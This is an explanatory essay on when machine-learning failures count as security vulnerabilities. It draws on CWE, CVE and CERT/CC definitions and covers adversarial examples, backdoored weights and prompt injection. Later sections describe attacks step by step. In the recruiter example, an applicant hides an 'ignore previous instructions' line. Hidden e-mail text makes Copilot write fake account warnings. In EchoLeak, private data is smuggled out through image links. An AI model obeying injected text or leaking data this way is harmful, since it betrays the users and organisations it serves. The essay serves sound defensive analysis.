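# When a machine-learning failure is a security vulnerability: how the context of use decides

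## Failures, weaknesses and vulnerabilities: the terms needed

Machine-learning models make mistakes, and an attacker can cause some of them deliberately. Security specialists distinguish between failures, weaknesses and vulnerabilities in ordinary software. They now apply the same terms to systems that learn from data, where the differences are easier to miss.

An image classifier is a model that assigns pictures to categories. One might sort the pictures in a private photo album by who appears in them. If someone alters a photograph of the owner's sister too slightly for a person to notice, the classifier may file it under a cousin's name, and the owner has to move it to the right folder. The same classifier might also control the lock of a block of flats, opening the door for any face it takes for a resident's. A stranger who has worked out the right alteration, perhaps a pattern on the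 frame of a pair of glasses, could then walk in because the classifier makes the same kind of mistake.

### From failure to incident

A *failure mode* is a recurring way that a model gives wrong or unwanted output, whether or not anyone provokes it. Mistaking one face for another is a failure mode of this classifier, both in the album and at the door.

A *weakness* is a type of flaw that can lead to vulnerabilities in some products. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of weakness types. Its *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". The catalogue's entry for the classifier's weakness, *CWE-1039*, covers products that recognise images, sounds or other complex input and cope badly with input built to mislead them. According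 to MITRE, this weakness can lead to a vulnerability when the classifications feed security-critical decisions, and the consequences "depend on how the application applies or integrates the affected algorithm".

Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) point out in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that the CWE specification leaves unclear whether a flaw counts as a weakness where it can do no harm. Their example is faulty code that no input can reach. They leave the ambiguity unresolved because guidance on secure programming advises against such code either way. The same question arises for the album, where nothing bad can come of misleading the classifier. It is simplest to say that the album has the weakness, since the classifier is as easy to mislead there as anywhere else.

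The classifier's mistake becomes a *vulnerability* when the classifier controls the door, because it lets someone break the residents' rule that strangers stay outside. Windows Hello, the biometric login of Microsoft's operating system, is a real counterpart to the door. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-26644* describes a flaw in it that lets an unauthorised person at the machine use adversarial input to pass for someone else, and classifies the flaw as CWE-1039.

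An *exploit* is whatever an attacker uses to turn a vulnerability into a breach, such as the patterned glasses at the door. The altered photograph in the album causes the same classifier to make the same error, but it is not an exploit because it breaches nothing. *Exploitability* is how feasible it is for a real attacker to use a flaw to cause harm in a given deployment. It is a matter of degree, and is low if the glasses work only under laboratory lighting. An *incident* begins once the stranger has actually gone in, so a lock may have a vulnerability for years without an incident.

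CWE names types of flaw so that developers can recognise and avoid them. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) gives each publicly known vulnerability an identifier, so that people can be sure they mean the same one. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, which helps people decide which vulnerabilities to repair first. *CWE-1427*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), shows all three. The weakness is a failure to keep outside text separate from a developer's instructions to a language model. CVE-2026-123653 is one case, found in versions of the open-source program DeepSeek-Reasonix up to 2.52.0. Its scores range from 5.3 to 7.5, depending on the CVSS version.

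### Why a defect alone is not enough

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability* defines a vulnerability as "a set of conditions or behaviors" that makes it possible to break a security policy, whether someone has stated that policy or it is only implied. CERT/CC is a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that works on the handling and disclosure of vulnerabilities. The causes it lists are software defects, configuration and design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems, and changes in the environment. The lock's maker, for example, may have written the program correctly and still have let the door open on too weak a resemblance.

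A *security policy* defines what a system must not allow, and for whom, whether it is written down or merely assumed. Most policies are assumed, as MITRE notes in its glossary. The album would acquire a policy if its maker added a feature that sends each friend the pictures in which that friend appears. A wrong label would then send a private picture to the wrong person, so the album would have a vulnerability even though the classifier had not changed.

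The current definition in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) has two parts, separated by a semicolon. The first defines a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit, with "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". These are the traditional aims of computer security: keeping information from people who should not have it, keeping systems and data safe from unauthorised change, and keeping the service usable. The second part repeats CERT/CC's wording. The semicolon leaves it unclear whether a flaw must satisfy both parts, but another rule settles most cases: conditions without a security impact should not count as vulnerabilities. The examples of impact are greater access for an attacker, reduced availability of the target, or some other violation of policy, and the misfiled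 photograph involves none of these.

Whether a failure is a vulnerability depends a good deal on what "integrity" means. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) defines it as an assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system. If it meant instead that the output is correct, every misfiled photograph would be a vulnerability. The paper also classes altered inputs as attacks on integrity, although the attacker modifies only her own query. One way to reconcile this with the definition is to say that integrity fails when someone gains an influence over the result that the policy denies her. The album's owner may decide where her pictures go, so her influence over the sorting is not an integrity failure, but a stranger's influence over who passes the door is.

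Older definitions of a vulnerability tied it more closely to a defect. NIST, the American standards institute, still displays a CVE definition that places the weakness in "the computational logic (e.g., code)" of software and hardware, and under which the fix is typically a change to the code. This definition fits a trained classifier badly, because the classifier's parameters came from training and there may be no faulty line to correct. Spring and colleagues report that in 2020 the CVE programme used no strict definition. An issue had to count as a vulnerability if the product's owner considered it one, and should count if the organisation assigning the identifier found that it violated the product's security policy. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) already contained the present definition.

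Two exceptions in the CVE Program's current rules affect recognition systems. A physical attack does not normally count unless the product has a security feature, a supported claim or a policy against it. Breaking down the door is not a vulnerability in the lock, but defeating the face check is, because the check exists to keep strangers out. The rules also normally exclude the ability to get past "inherently imperfect" detection, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. A spam filter that misses one cleverly worded message seems to fall under this exception. But every trained classifier is imperfect, including the one in the lock, and the wording leaves unclear where detection ends and access control begins. The Windows Hello flaw received its identifier in 2025, under the 2024 rules, which had a similar exception. This suggests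 that a biometric login counts as access control.

### Model, system and product

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) uses "AI model" to mean only the parameters, the numbers that training produces. An "AI system" has a model as a key component and includes everything around it: preprocessing software, physical sensors, logical rules, hardware, and the people involved and their permissions. In the door example, the system includes the camera, the program that crops the face out of the frame, the list of residents, the score at which the lock opens, and the porter, if there is one.

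An attacker may target any of these parts. Spring and colleagues imagine someone tampering with the benchmark data that a company uses to check its model. The model then seems to be getting worse for no known reason, and the company wastes time and money retraining it. Spring and colleagues also mention buffer overflows, a common programming error in handling memory, in the machine-learning library TensorFlow. Existing procedures deal with those easily because they are ordinary bugs in the software around a model.

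Vendors release products, and customers run instances of them. CERT/CC compares a product to a make and model of car, and an instance to one particular car. The face lock in the manufacturer's catalogue is a product, and the lock installed on one building, with its own settings and porter, is an instance. CVE identifiers mostly refer to products, so an identifier doesn't indicate whether this porter would have noticed the glasses. A *deployment* is the setting in which people use a model: who supplies its input, what data and tools it can access, and who or what acts on its output.

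### Two meanings of "threat model"

A *threat model* describes who might attack, what they can do and what they want. Spring and colleagues found that two communities use the term in ways that differ subtly enough to cause misunderstandings. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, who study attacks on models and defences against them, use it much as mathematical cryptographers do, to mean assumptions they state in order to work out what follows. People who defend running systems use it to mean what they have learned by investigating what attackers can do or have done before.

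The most popular assumption limits the size of the alteration. Write *x* for the original picture as a list of pixel values, *δ* for the changes to those values, and *f* for the classifier. The attacker succeeds if she finds a *δ* such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Here ε is a small number the researcher fixes in advance, and ‖δ‖ₚ, the Lₚ norm, measures the size of the change. It is the *p*-th root of the sum of the absolute pixel changes, each raised to the power *p*. With *p* = 2, this is the straight-line distance between the two pictures. As *p* grows without limit, it approaches the largest change to any single pixel.

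Spring and colleagues grant that such limits keep the analysis tractable and help researchers understand the basic properties of models, but they object that real systems seldom impose them. Permission to write to a file is often all or nothing, and a person who can change a picture slightly can usually replace it altogether.

At the door, the assumption is wrong in two ways. It overstates what the stranger can do, because she cannot edit the camera's pixels. She can change only her appearance, and the change has to work as distance, angle and light vary. It also understates what she can do, because she need not keep her changes small and may arrive in a full mask. A porter who stopped the mask but overlooked the glasses would restore a limit of sorts, and Spring and colleagues name human guards among the mechanisms that might enforce one. Without such a limit, a proof that the classifier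 withstands every alteration smaller than ε can be sound and still be of little use to the residents.

Threat models also differ in how much access the attacker has. An attacker with full access ("white box" in older writing) has the model itself and can inspect and modify its parts. An attacker with query access ("black box") can only submit inputs and observe the responses, which is often enough for an attack.

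### Common failures of machine-learning models

Siva Kumar and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft and Harvard University, drew up their 2019 list of machine-learning failures to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary. It has eleven intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert the system, and six unintentional ones, in which the system produces a result that is formally correct but completely unsafe. They judged that in seven of the eleven intentional failures, the attacker violates no traditional rule of access and submits queries just as a legitimate customer would. A model's security policy therefore has to cover what people may use queries to do, as well as who may send them.

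The division by intent is not firm. The list classes blurred or tilted images as unintentional failures and deliberately perturbed ones as intentional, though both can produce the same wrong answer. If the lock mistakes strangers for residents at dusk, the failure is unintentional, but a burglar who learns of it can exploit it. Spring and colleagues thought the eleven intentional failures were best understood as candidates for CWE, which then had a single entry on adversarial attacks. CWE has since gained a view for the field, MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*.

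An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gives the wrong output. In one experiment that Siva Kumar and colleagues cite, adding noise to an X-ray changed a model's reading from normal to abnormal. An input can also mislead a model without being an attack. Musser and colleagues give the example of sunglasses, which make a face harder to recognise whatever the wearer intended.

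In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or e-mail that the system fetches, and the language model follows them as if its user had given them. This can happen because the model receives the user's request and the fetched material as the same kind of text. CIRCL cautions that the root cause may then be that the application drew on a source it should not have trusted, which is a different weakness from CWE-1427.

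*Repetition of memorised training data* occurs when a model reproduces passages from the material it learned from, sometimes word for word. The passages may include a private address or a password that someone left on a public page. A user can cause this accidentally or deliberately. The 2019 list has no entry for it.

A *poisoned* model has learned from data that an attacker tampered with. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe an experiment on a model that predicts doses of the anticoagulant warfarin, in which malicious samples at a rate of 8 per cent changed the dose by about 75 per cent for half of the patients. A *backdoored* model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a particular sticker. Ordinary testing is unlikely to include the trigger.

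## Why the deployment decides, and where that argument stops

When security specialists say that context decides whether a model's failure matters, they may mean any of three things. They may mean that the same flaw is a vulnerability in one deployment and not in another, as with the face classifier in the album and at the door. They may mean only that the flaw does more damage in some deployments than in others. Or they may mean that whoever builds or runs the deployment should deal with the flaw, rather than whoever made the model. An argument for one of these claims does not by itself support the others.

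Suppose the same type of lock guards a block of flats and a hospital's drug store. The patterned glasses open both, so both are vulnerable, but a break-in at the drug store is likely to do more harm. Suppose also that only the company that trained the classifier has the data and computers to retrain it. The flaw is a vulnerability because the classifier controls a door, but the landlord cannot remove the flaw and can only hire a porter or go back to keys.

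### Aeroplanes, stop signs and sunglasses

Spring and colleagues argue that vulnerabilities arise where a system interacts with its environment, so a change in the environment can create one. Their example, which comes from co-author Allen Householder, is that buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities before aeroplanes were invented. The invention changed the buildings' environment by making a damaging impact possible. Similarly, stickers on stop signs were not a vulnerability of any machine-learning system until there were self-driving cars.

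A new deployment can create a vulnerability by giving an attacker new means, or by giving a model's mistakes something to harm. The aeroplane example is of the first kind. Owners always wanted their buildings to stand, so the policy existed before aeroplanes did, and only the means of violating it was missing. The stop-sign example is of the second kind. People could put stickers on stop signs long before cars used models to recognise the signs, but a model that misread a photograph of a sign endangered nobody.

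CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions and lists environmental changes among the causes. This favours Spring and colleagues over the objection that the building would always have suffered if something so heavy had hit it so fast, and that aeroplanes only made an old flaw exploitable. A drawback of accepting the definition is that a list of a system's vulnerabilities can go out of date even when nobody has changed the system.

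Spring and colleagues also limit the kind of policy that counts. Organisations, including governments, often use machine learning to make or enforce policy, and these systems can bias the results. Whether a system is fair, or faithful to the policy choice behind it, is not usually a security question, and they leave it aside. Musser and colleagues report on a July 2022 workshop, convened by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a programme at Stanford, where experts from industry, universities, law and government were less sure of the boundary. Several thought that, in some important respects, AI vulnerabilities resemble algorithmic bias more than they resemble ordinary software flaws.

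Musser and colleagues describe "deep uncertainty" about what counts as a vulnerability in an AI system. They use the example of sunglasses to show how hard it is to tell a worrying attack from neutral or even expected behaviour, though they don't think this problem is necessarily unique to AI. A picture of a face in sunglasses isn't enough to tell which it is, because the answer depends partly on how the classifier is used. If it controls the door to a residential building, a resident it fails to recognise stays outside until she takes her sunglasses off. If a casino uses the same classifier to spot people it has banned, a banned person it fails to recognise gets in. Even then, it is hard to call the sunglasses an attack if the casino lets its guests wear them.

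The deployment can also change the model itself. Some organisations keep retraining a model on new data, and others run locally adapted versions of a central model on many devices. Musser and colleagues warn that attacks and defences may not transfer well between such versions. The glasses might then open one lock but not another of the same make.

### NVIDIA's claim that the flaw lies in the application

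In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, NVIDIA goes further and argues that a model is working correctly when it applies its parameters to whatever input it receives. If an attacker copies the model by querying it, extracts its training data or misleads it, NVIDIA places the flaw in the application that allowed unlimited queries or failed to detect the attack. On this view, memorisation, bias and susceptibility to adversarial examples are statistical properties of models, which application designers should mitigate but which don't justify a CVE identifier.

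NVIDIA proposes two tests for assigning an identifier. The first is whether the model has failed in its intended function in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA concludes that almost all cases fail both tests, because anyone with unrestricted access can attack any model in the same familiar ways.

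A flaw common to all models might be a vulnerability in each of them and still make a useless catalogue entry. NVIDIA's second test therefore concerns record-keeping, and the claim about whether such a flaw is a vulnerability has to rest on the first test.

That test depends on what a model's function is. A model that takes a stop sign for a speed limit has failed if its function is to recognise stop signs, but not if its function is to apply parameters to an input. Under the second definition no classifier can fail, so the test excludes every model. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, gives an example in which the design itself is at fault. A medical insurer's model sorts applicants into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes or low risk. It has no other outputs, and nothing checks the records before they reach it. A short-sighted patient,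 on Papernot's account, belongs in none of the three groups, but the model still has to choose one, so it gives a wrong answer while working as designed.

A system can work as designed and still have a vulnerability under the usual definitions. CERT/CC counts design decisions among the causes of vulnerabilities. Under the CVE Program's current rules, insecure default settings should count as vulnerabilities, even though software with such a setting does what its maker built it to do. The rules make no general exception for models. The We Speak CVE podcast episode *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, with three members of the CVE Board, covers how CVE identifiers are assigned in a technology-neutral way, with artificial intelligence as one example.

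NVIDIA has mixed commercial interests in the question. It publishes models, and under its proposal hardly any of their failures would receive an identifier. But it also publishes frameworks, and the proposal would assign many of the identifiers to frameworks.

Two recorded cases fit the proposal in part. Musser and colleagues mention CVE-2019-20634, which concerns an attacker who copies a spam filter's model by querying it and uses the copy to get past the filter. The entry belongs to a product, Proofpoint Email Protection, as NVIDIA would want. Spring and colleagues mention CVE-2019-8760, a vulnerability in Face ID, the face login on Apple's devices. This entry also belongs to a product, and a mistaken match was a vulnerability because Face ID is used for login. But Apple fixed the flaw by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple made both the product and the models, so it was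 clear who should fix them.

According to Papernot, a model is only as secure as the system that hosts it, but the system's security can also depend on the model. His example is a network controller that uses a model to detect intrusions. If an attacker can manipulate the model's judgements, the whole network may become unavailable, even if the code around the model is well written.

### Where the comparison with SQL fails

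NVIDIA compares the model to a database queried in SQL, the standard database language. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a command into a form field, such as one for a surname, and the application pastes it into its own query. NVIDIA describes the "blind" variant, in which the attacker uses queries to extract sensitive data one bit at a time. The database works as designed throughout, and the fault lies with the application for giving the attacker raw access to it.

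That verdict seems fair because the application's developers had a better option, the parameterised query. In such a query, the application fixes the command in advance and passes the user's text separately as a value, so the database engine cannot interpret the text as an instruction.

Language models offer no such option, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. He imagines a recruiter's system that uses a language model to score job applications. One candidate hides a sentence in her application telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve her for interview. This indirect prompt injection works because the model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and nothing in that process distinguishes instructions from data.

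Developers can mark the outside text, train the model to prioritize the real instructions, or try to detect attacks. David C expects such measures to make attacks harder without stopping them. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording her sentence. Musser and colleagues also noted in 2023 that CWE has a class of flaws that involve separating input from code, but that the usual tactics against those flaws do not generally seem to work for AI.

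David C prefers to think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they cannot fully fix a language model and thinks there is a good chance they never will.

Like NVIDIA, he nevertheless recommends addressing the problem mainly in the application around the model. He calls prompt injection a class of application vulnerability, and he recommends ordinary software safeguards that limit what the system can do whatever the model produces. He is attracted to the rule that a model handling material from some party should have only that party's privileges, so an assistant that reads e-mail from strangers would have no access to privileged tools. He suggests that if the remaining risk is too high, the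 task may not suit a language model.

The claims about existence and severity therefore still hold for prompt injection. A hidden instruction violates no policy if the model has no secrets or tools and nobody acts on its answer, and David C equates the possible damage with the worst an attacker could do if she had the tools herself. The claim about repair needs a qualification, because an application's developers can contain the damage but cannot remove the cause. They may take every available precaution and still have a vulnerable product, so the SQL comparison makes them look negligent when they may not be.

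### A vulnerability in an algorithm

In March 2020 CERT/CC published VU#425163, a note on what it called "a vulnerability in the algorithm". The algorithm is gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, which adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the error. If any flaw belongs to a model regardless of where it is deployed, a flaw in gradient descent should.

Write *θ* for the parameters, *f*(*θ*, *x*) for the network's answer to an input *x*, *y* for the correct label, and *L* for a measure of error. Training looks for the *θ* that makes the expected error as small as possible:

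minimise over θ: E[L(f(θ, x), y)].

Finding the best model parameters *θ* often takes too much work, so developers settle for ones that are good enough. According to CERT/CC, an attacker can then make the model assign a completely different label by changing the input by less than some arbitrary ε.

CERT/CC's claim cannot be true for every ε. If a network's scores vary continuously with the input and one label clearly scores highest, small enough changes to the input leave that label the same. The claim is best understood to mean that the change needed to alter the label is small enough to be useful to an attacker. How small that is depends on the application.

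CERT/CC estimated that an attack would take anywhere from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time. Its examples are speech recognition that transcribes a recording as whatever the attacker chose, eyeglass frames that make a face recogniser identify the wearer as someone else, and a 2019 demonstration on a closed road in which stickers on the road surface made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended the usual layers of protection around the model and training on adversarial examples, which makes attacks harder but does not rule them out. It left the severity score blank and notified no vendors, because the note concerns no particular product.

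CERT/CC tracked the flaw under its own number, without a CVE identifier. Three of the note's four authors also worked on Spring and colleagues' paper, which asks whether the flaw would have qualified for one. They applied the rules then in force, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules*. Three of these bear on whether there is a vulnerability at all:

- The rule that defers to the product's owner gives no clear answer, because nobody owns gradient descent, which researchers were already using on neural networks in the late 1980s.
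- On the rule about the product's security policy, Spring and colleagues suggest that a tolerated error rate might be such a policy. Suppose the door may admit one stranger in 100,000. Someone with the right glasses gets in every time, and the rate no longer holds. They concede that security analysts may find policies about probabilities hard to reason about.
- An issue may count if it has a negative impact. Some systems trained by gradient descent would suffer no security impact from an attack, but it seems likely that others would.

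Spring and colleagues rest their case on the rules about policy and impact, together with the discretion that the assigning organisation had.

Spring and colleagues then considered how many identifiers to assign. Where products shared a flaw because they used the same functionality or specification, the number depended on whether that functionality or specification could be used securely. If it could, each vulnerable implementation needed its own identifier. If there was "no option" for secure use, a single identifier covered them all. They contrasted gradient descent, a method of training models, with floating-point arithmetic, the approximate way in which computers handle fractions. Floating-point arithmetic has known errors that can lead to vulnerabilities, but programmers know how to handle it safely, so the vulnerabilities are attributed to the programs that don't. No one knew a secure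 way to train a model by gradient descent, so they concluded that the algorithm itself needed one identifier.

The flaw met the remaining rules. It was public, had no identifier yet, fell within CERT/CC's remit, and affected systems that customers controlled. Spring and colleagues found that, under a literal reading of the rules, VU#425163 seemed to deserve an identifier.

Two steps in this reasoning are open to question. The rule about secure use appeared under the heading "How Many Vulnerabilities?" and presupposes at least one. The lack of a secure method therefore helps place the vulnerability in the algorithm but does not show that there is one. "Secure use" is also ambiguous. Nobody could train a classifier that withstood every attack, but every day the owner of the album securely uses one that can be fooled, because nobody gains anything by fooling it. If her use counts, each product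 in which the flaw does harm would need its own identifier under the rule.

The 2024 version of those rules kept similar wording, and Semgrep's *The CVE program’s new rules* calls its meaning uncertain. Semgrep, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, gives two examples from HTTP/2, a protocol for communication between browsers and websites. Neither flaw affected every use of the protocol, and neither had a single fix. Continuation Flood led to dozens of identifiers for products and none for the protocol, while Rapid Reset led to one for the protocol.

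Several of CERT/CC's own analysts disagreed with the result. They thought VU#425163 and similar issues might be better treated as a category of vulnerability, such as a CWE entry. One recurring concern was that the algorithm has no owner. Another was that attackers control the input of some models far more than that of others, so a system's use of gradient descent doesn't show that anyone can exploit it. They also worried that many organisations must promptly fix any vulnerability that has an identifier, when the only known remedy here was general protection around the system. Spring and colleagues left open whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

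The analysts have the better argument about whether a vulnerability exists. Gradient descent leaves a weakness in the models it trains, and whether that weakness becomes a vulnerability depends on the deployment. CERT/CC supports the claim about severity in its own note, which says that the impact varies widely with the model's purpose and the system around it. The claim about repair is the weakest. People who deploy a model can protect it, but a real fix would have to come from those who develop training methods, and they did not yet have one.

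### The MD5 precedent

Spring and colleagues cite CVE-2004-2761, an identifier assigned to the MD5 hash algorithm, as a precedent for VU#425163. MD5 turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and the CVE records that someone can construct two different files with the same fingerprint, known as a collision. If a digital signature covers only the fingerprint, a signature on a harmless document is also valid for a harmful one with the same fingerprint. Spring and colleagues note that practical collision attacks in 2008 were probably the last time that vulnerability managers had to deal with a flaw in an algorithm.

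Here too the damage depends on use. A program that uses MD5 only to detect accidental corruption in downloads is little affected if someone can construct collisions. But a cryptographic hash function is meant to make collisions infeasible to find, and developers build signatures and protocols on that assurance. The assurance works as a security policy for every product that relies on the algorithm. Gradient descent reduces average error on examples like those in the training data, but it came with no comparable assurance about inputs chosen by an attacker.

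The claim that deployment decides whether a vulnerability exists needs an exception for components built for a security purpose. It is reasonable to say that MD5 itself has a vulnerability, because its intended use supplies the context before anyone deploys it. The same could be said of a model sold as a malware detector, but hardly of a general image classifier. Even for components built for security, the severity of a vulnerability still depends on how they are used.

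The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, publishes the MD5 specification and could count as the vendor under the CVE rules of 2020. Spring and colleagues observe that an identifier for a protocol makes clear that its designers or the standards body must fix the flaw, because every implementation inherits it. MD5 is still a weaker precedent than it first appears, because application developers could also replace it with another hash function, while those who relied on gradient descent had no equally good substitute.

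### Deliberately backdoored weights

NVIDIA itself allows one exception, for models that someone has deliberately backdoored by tampering with the training data. The tampering produces a specific set of weights (the learned parameters) that misbehaves reproducibly. Such a model passes both of NVIDIA's tests, because an attacker can make it fail in its function and users could use an identifier to find the file they need to remove. NVIDIA concludes that these models "may warrant CVE-level tracking", though it often prefers checks on where data and weights came from.

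The CVE Program's current rules are about as cautious. A product that someone has modified to become malicious, for instance by adding a backdoor, may count as a vulnerability, but general-purpose malicious code, such as a program written from the start as a virus, must not. A popular classifier that someone has secretly altered could therefore receive a CVE identifier, at the discretion of the organisation that assigns it.

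This is the hardest case for the claim about existence. If integrity means that only authorised parties can modify the system, the tampering has violated it in every copy, including the one in the private album. The album's owner may never receive a picture that contains the trigger, but she has a classifier that a stranger altered without permission. It would be strange to tell her that she has no vulnerability until the stranger can reach her album, though one can still insist on it. She would presumably want a clean copy either way.

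The stop-sign example may even belong here. For the stickers, Spring and colleagues cite BadNets, a paper by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg whose subtitle refers to vulnerabilities in the machine-learning model supply chain. If a sticker works only because someone tampered with the model, using that model in a self-driving car puts people in danger, but the flaw was in the weights before anyone installed them.

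The severity of a backdoor still depends on the deployment, since the same trigger may misfile a photograph or send a car through a junction. But repair is mainly the job of whoever supplies the weights. The builder of an application does not know the trigger, while the supplier can withdraw the file and publish a clean one. No supplier could fix adversarial examples in general this way. Papernot judged in 2018 that defenders have an advantage against backdoors, because the attacker has to commit first and removing a backdoor is often easier than inserting a robust one.

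## Tracing a failure from attacker to harm

To judge whether a known failure is a vulnerability in a particular deployment, one can follow it from the person who might cause it to the person it would hurt. Five questions, asked in order, cover most cases:

1. What must not happen?
2. Who can put input in front of the model?
3. What private data can the model reach?
4. What can its output trigger, and does a person or another program check it first?
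5. Who gains, and who is hurt?

The answers to the last four questions depend on which unwanted outcome the shop names in answer to the first. An online shop's assistant might reveal customers' addresses to a stranger or pay a refund that nobody approved. A stranger who wants a refund doesn't need any addresses, so the shop has to go through the questions separately for each outcome.

### What a "no" rules out

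If no outcome is forbidden, the failure is not a vulnerability in that deployment, though it may still make the product worse. Most security policies are unstated, so it is worth asking the people the product affects before concluding this. They may object to things its developers never considered.

There is no attacker if everyone who can supply input is already entitled to bring about the outcome. A user who tricks a model into showing her own files gains no access she didn't already have. The model may still fail by accident. If she pastes in a web page, its author has also supplied input and could be an attacker.

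If the model has no access to private data, its failure cannot leak any. Private data includes what the user types into the conversation, what the model memorised in training, and the contents of any mailbox or folder connected to it. Even without this access, a failure could cause other harms, since a program can delete a file without reading it.

If the output triggers no action, it can do harm only through the person who reads it. Some triggered actions are easy to overlook. For example, a program that displays an answer may fetch an image from any address the answer contains, and that address can carry data to the server. A check on the output rules out harm only if it would catch that particular output. Someone who approves an outgoing e-mail may read the message carefully and still not notice that the recipient is wrong.

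If nobody gains, a deliberate attack is unlikely, but the vulnerability remains and someone could later find a use for it. If nobody is hurt, the outcome given in the first answer probably didn't matter.

### One language model in three products

Suppose that three products use the same language model, which sometimes follows instructions hidden in the text it reads.

| | Chat window | E-mail summariser | Assistant |
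|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies input | The user | The user and anyone who e-mails her | The user and anyone who e-mails her |
| Private data | None | The e-mail it summarises | The whole mailbox |
| What the output can do | Appear as plain text | Appear as plain text | Appear on screen or leave as an e-mail |
| Check before it takes effect | The user reads it | The user reads it | None |

A user who types a trick instruction into the chat window affects only herself. If she pastes in a stranger's article, an instruction hidden in it may distort the answer, but the stranger cannot use it to steal anything. Microsoft explained in July 2025 that any text in a model's input is meant to influence the output, and that it considers a prompt injection a vulnerability only when it has a security impact.

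The summariser cannot send anything out either, but it can mislead its reader. A stranger's e-mail might contain hidden instructions for the model to end its summary with a warning that the reader's account is locked and a telephone number to ring. If she rings the number and reads out her password, the attacker gets it from her, even though the product cannot send it.

Whether this is a vulnerability depends on what the sender is entitled to do. She is entitled to influence the summary, because it is supposed to report what she wrote, but not to add warnings that appear to come from the product. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* argues that readers may also trust such a warning more than the same words in the e-mail.

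Permiso, a security company, produced such warnings in Microsoft's Copilot. The result depended on where the user asked for the summary. Outlook's "Summarize" button sometimes flagged the hidden text and refused, the Copilot pane in Outlook was usually more cautious, and Copilot in Teams was the most likely to comply. Microsoft reproduced the behaviour in January 2026 and finished fixing it in March.

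The summaries could do more than mislead the reader, because they could contain links. In some tests, Copilot put recent internal messages into a link that would have sent them to the attacker if clicked. Microsoft recorded the flaw as information disclosure, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), so we can't tell from the record whether the false warning alone would have qualified. But a Copilot flaw can qualify without a leak. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42893* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's record of a tampering vulnerability in Outlook for iOS that Microsoft rated as having no effect on confidentiality.

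Ordinary businesses also try to influence what AI assistants tell users. Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button* reports 50 such attempts by 31 companies in 60 days. A button on a company's website opened the visitor's assistant with a prepared request that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The company gains if the assistant later recommends it, and the user may get worse advice, although no data leaves the product. Microsoft counted attempts, and their success varied across assistants and over time.

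The assistant in the third column has all the summariser's problems and can also leak data. An attacker could use a hidden instruction to make it find a password-reset message and forward it to him. Its developers could remove its ability to send e-mail, which would leave a summariser that can search more mail. They could instead keep strangers' e-mail away from the model, which would block this attacker but also stop the user from asking about much of her e-mail.

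### EchoLeak

In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office programs. Aim Labs, the research group of a security start-up, had reported it in January and called it EchoLeak. Ravia (2025) gives Aim Labs' account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

The outcome to prevent was that an outsider reads an organisation's internal data. Only employees could use Copilot, but anyone could supply input by e-mailing one of them, because Copilot searches the user's mailbox for material relevant to her questions. It could also reach her files and chat history, and its answers could contain images. The attack had six links:

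1. The e-mail passed a filter for injected instructions, because its wording seemed to address the employee rather than an AI system.
2. When she later asked Copilot about some ordinary matter, it retrieved the e-mail along with internal material.
3. The model followed the e-mail's instructions and put private data into the address of an image.
4. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers but did not recognise the format of this one.
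5. The browser requested the image as soon as the answer appeared.
6. The browser accepted images only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that passed the request on to the attacker's server.

Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open a link, though she did have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the e-mail. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar attack on Copilot, discovered in February 2024, in which the user had to click a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024.

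Willison (2025) attributes EchoLeak and similar attacks to a "lethal trifecta" of private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. These three conditions correspond to the second, third and fourth questions, and removing any one of them stops the theft. The trifecta does not cover the summariser's false warning, which needs no private data and no way to send data out.

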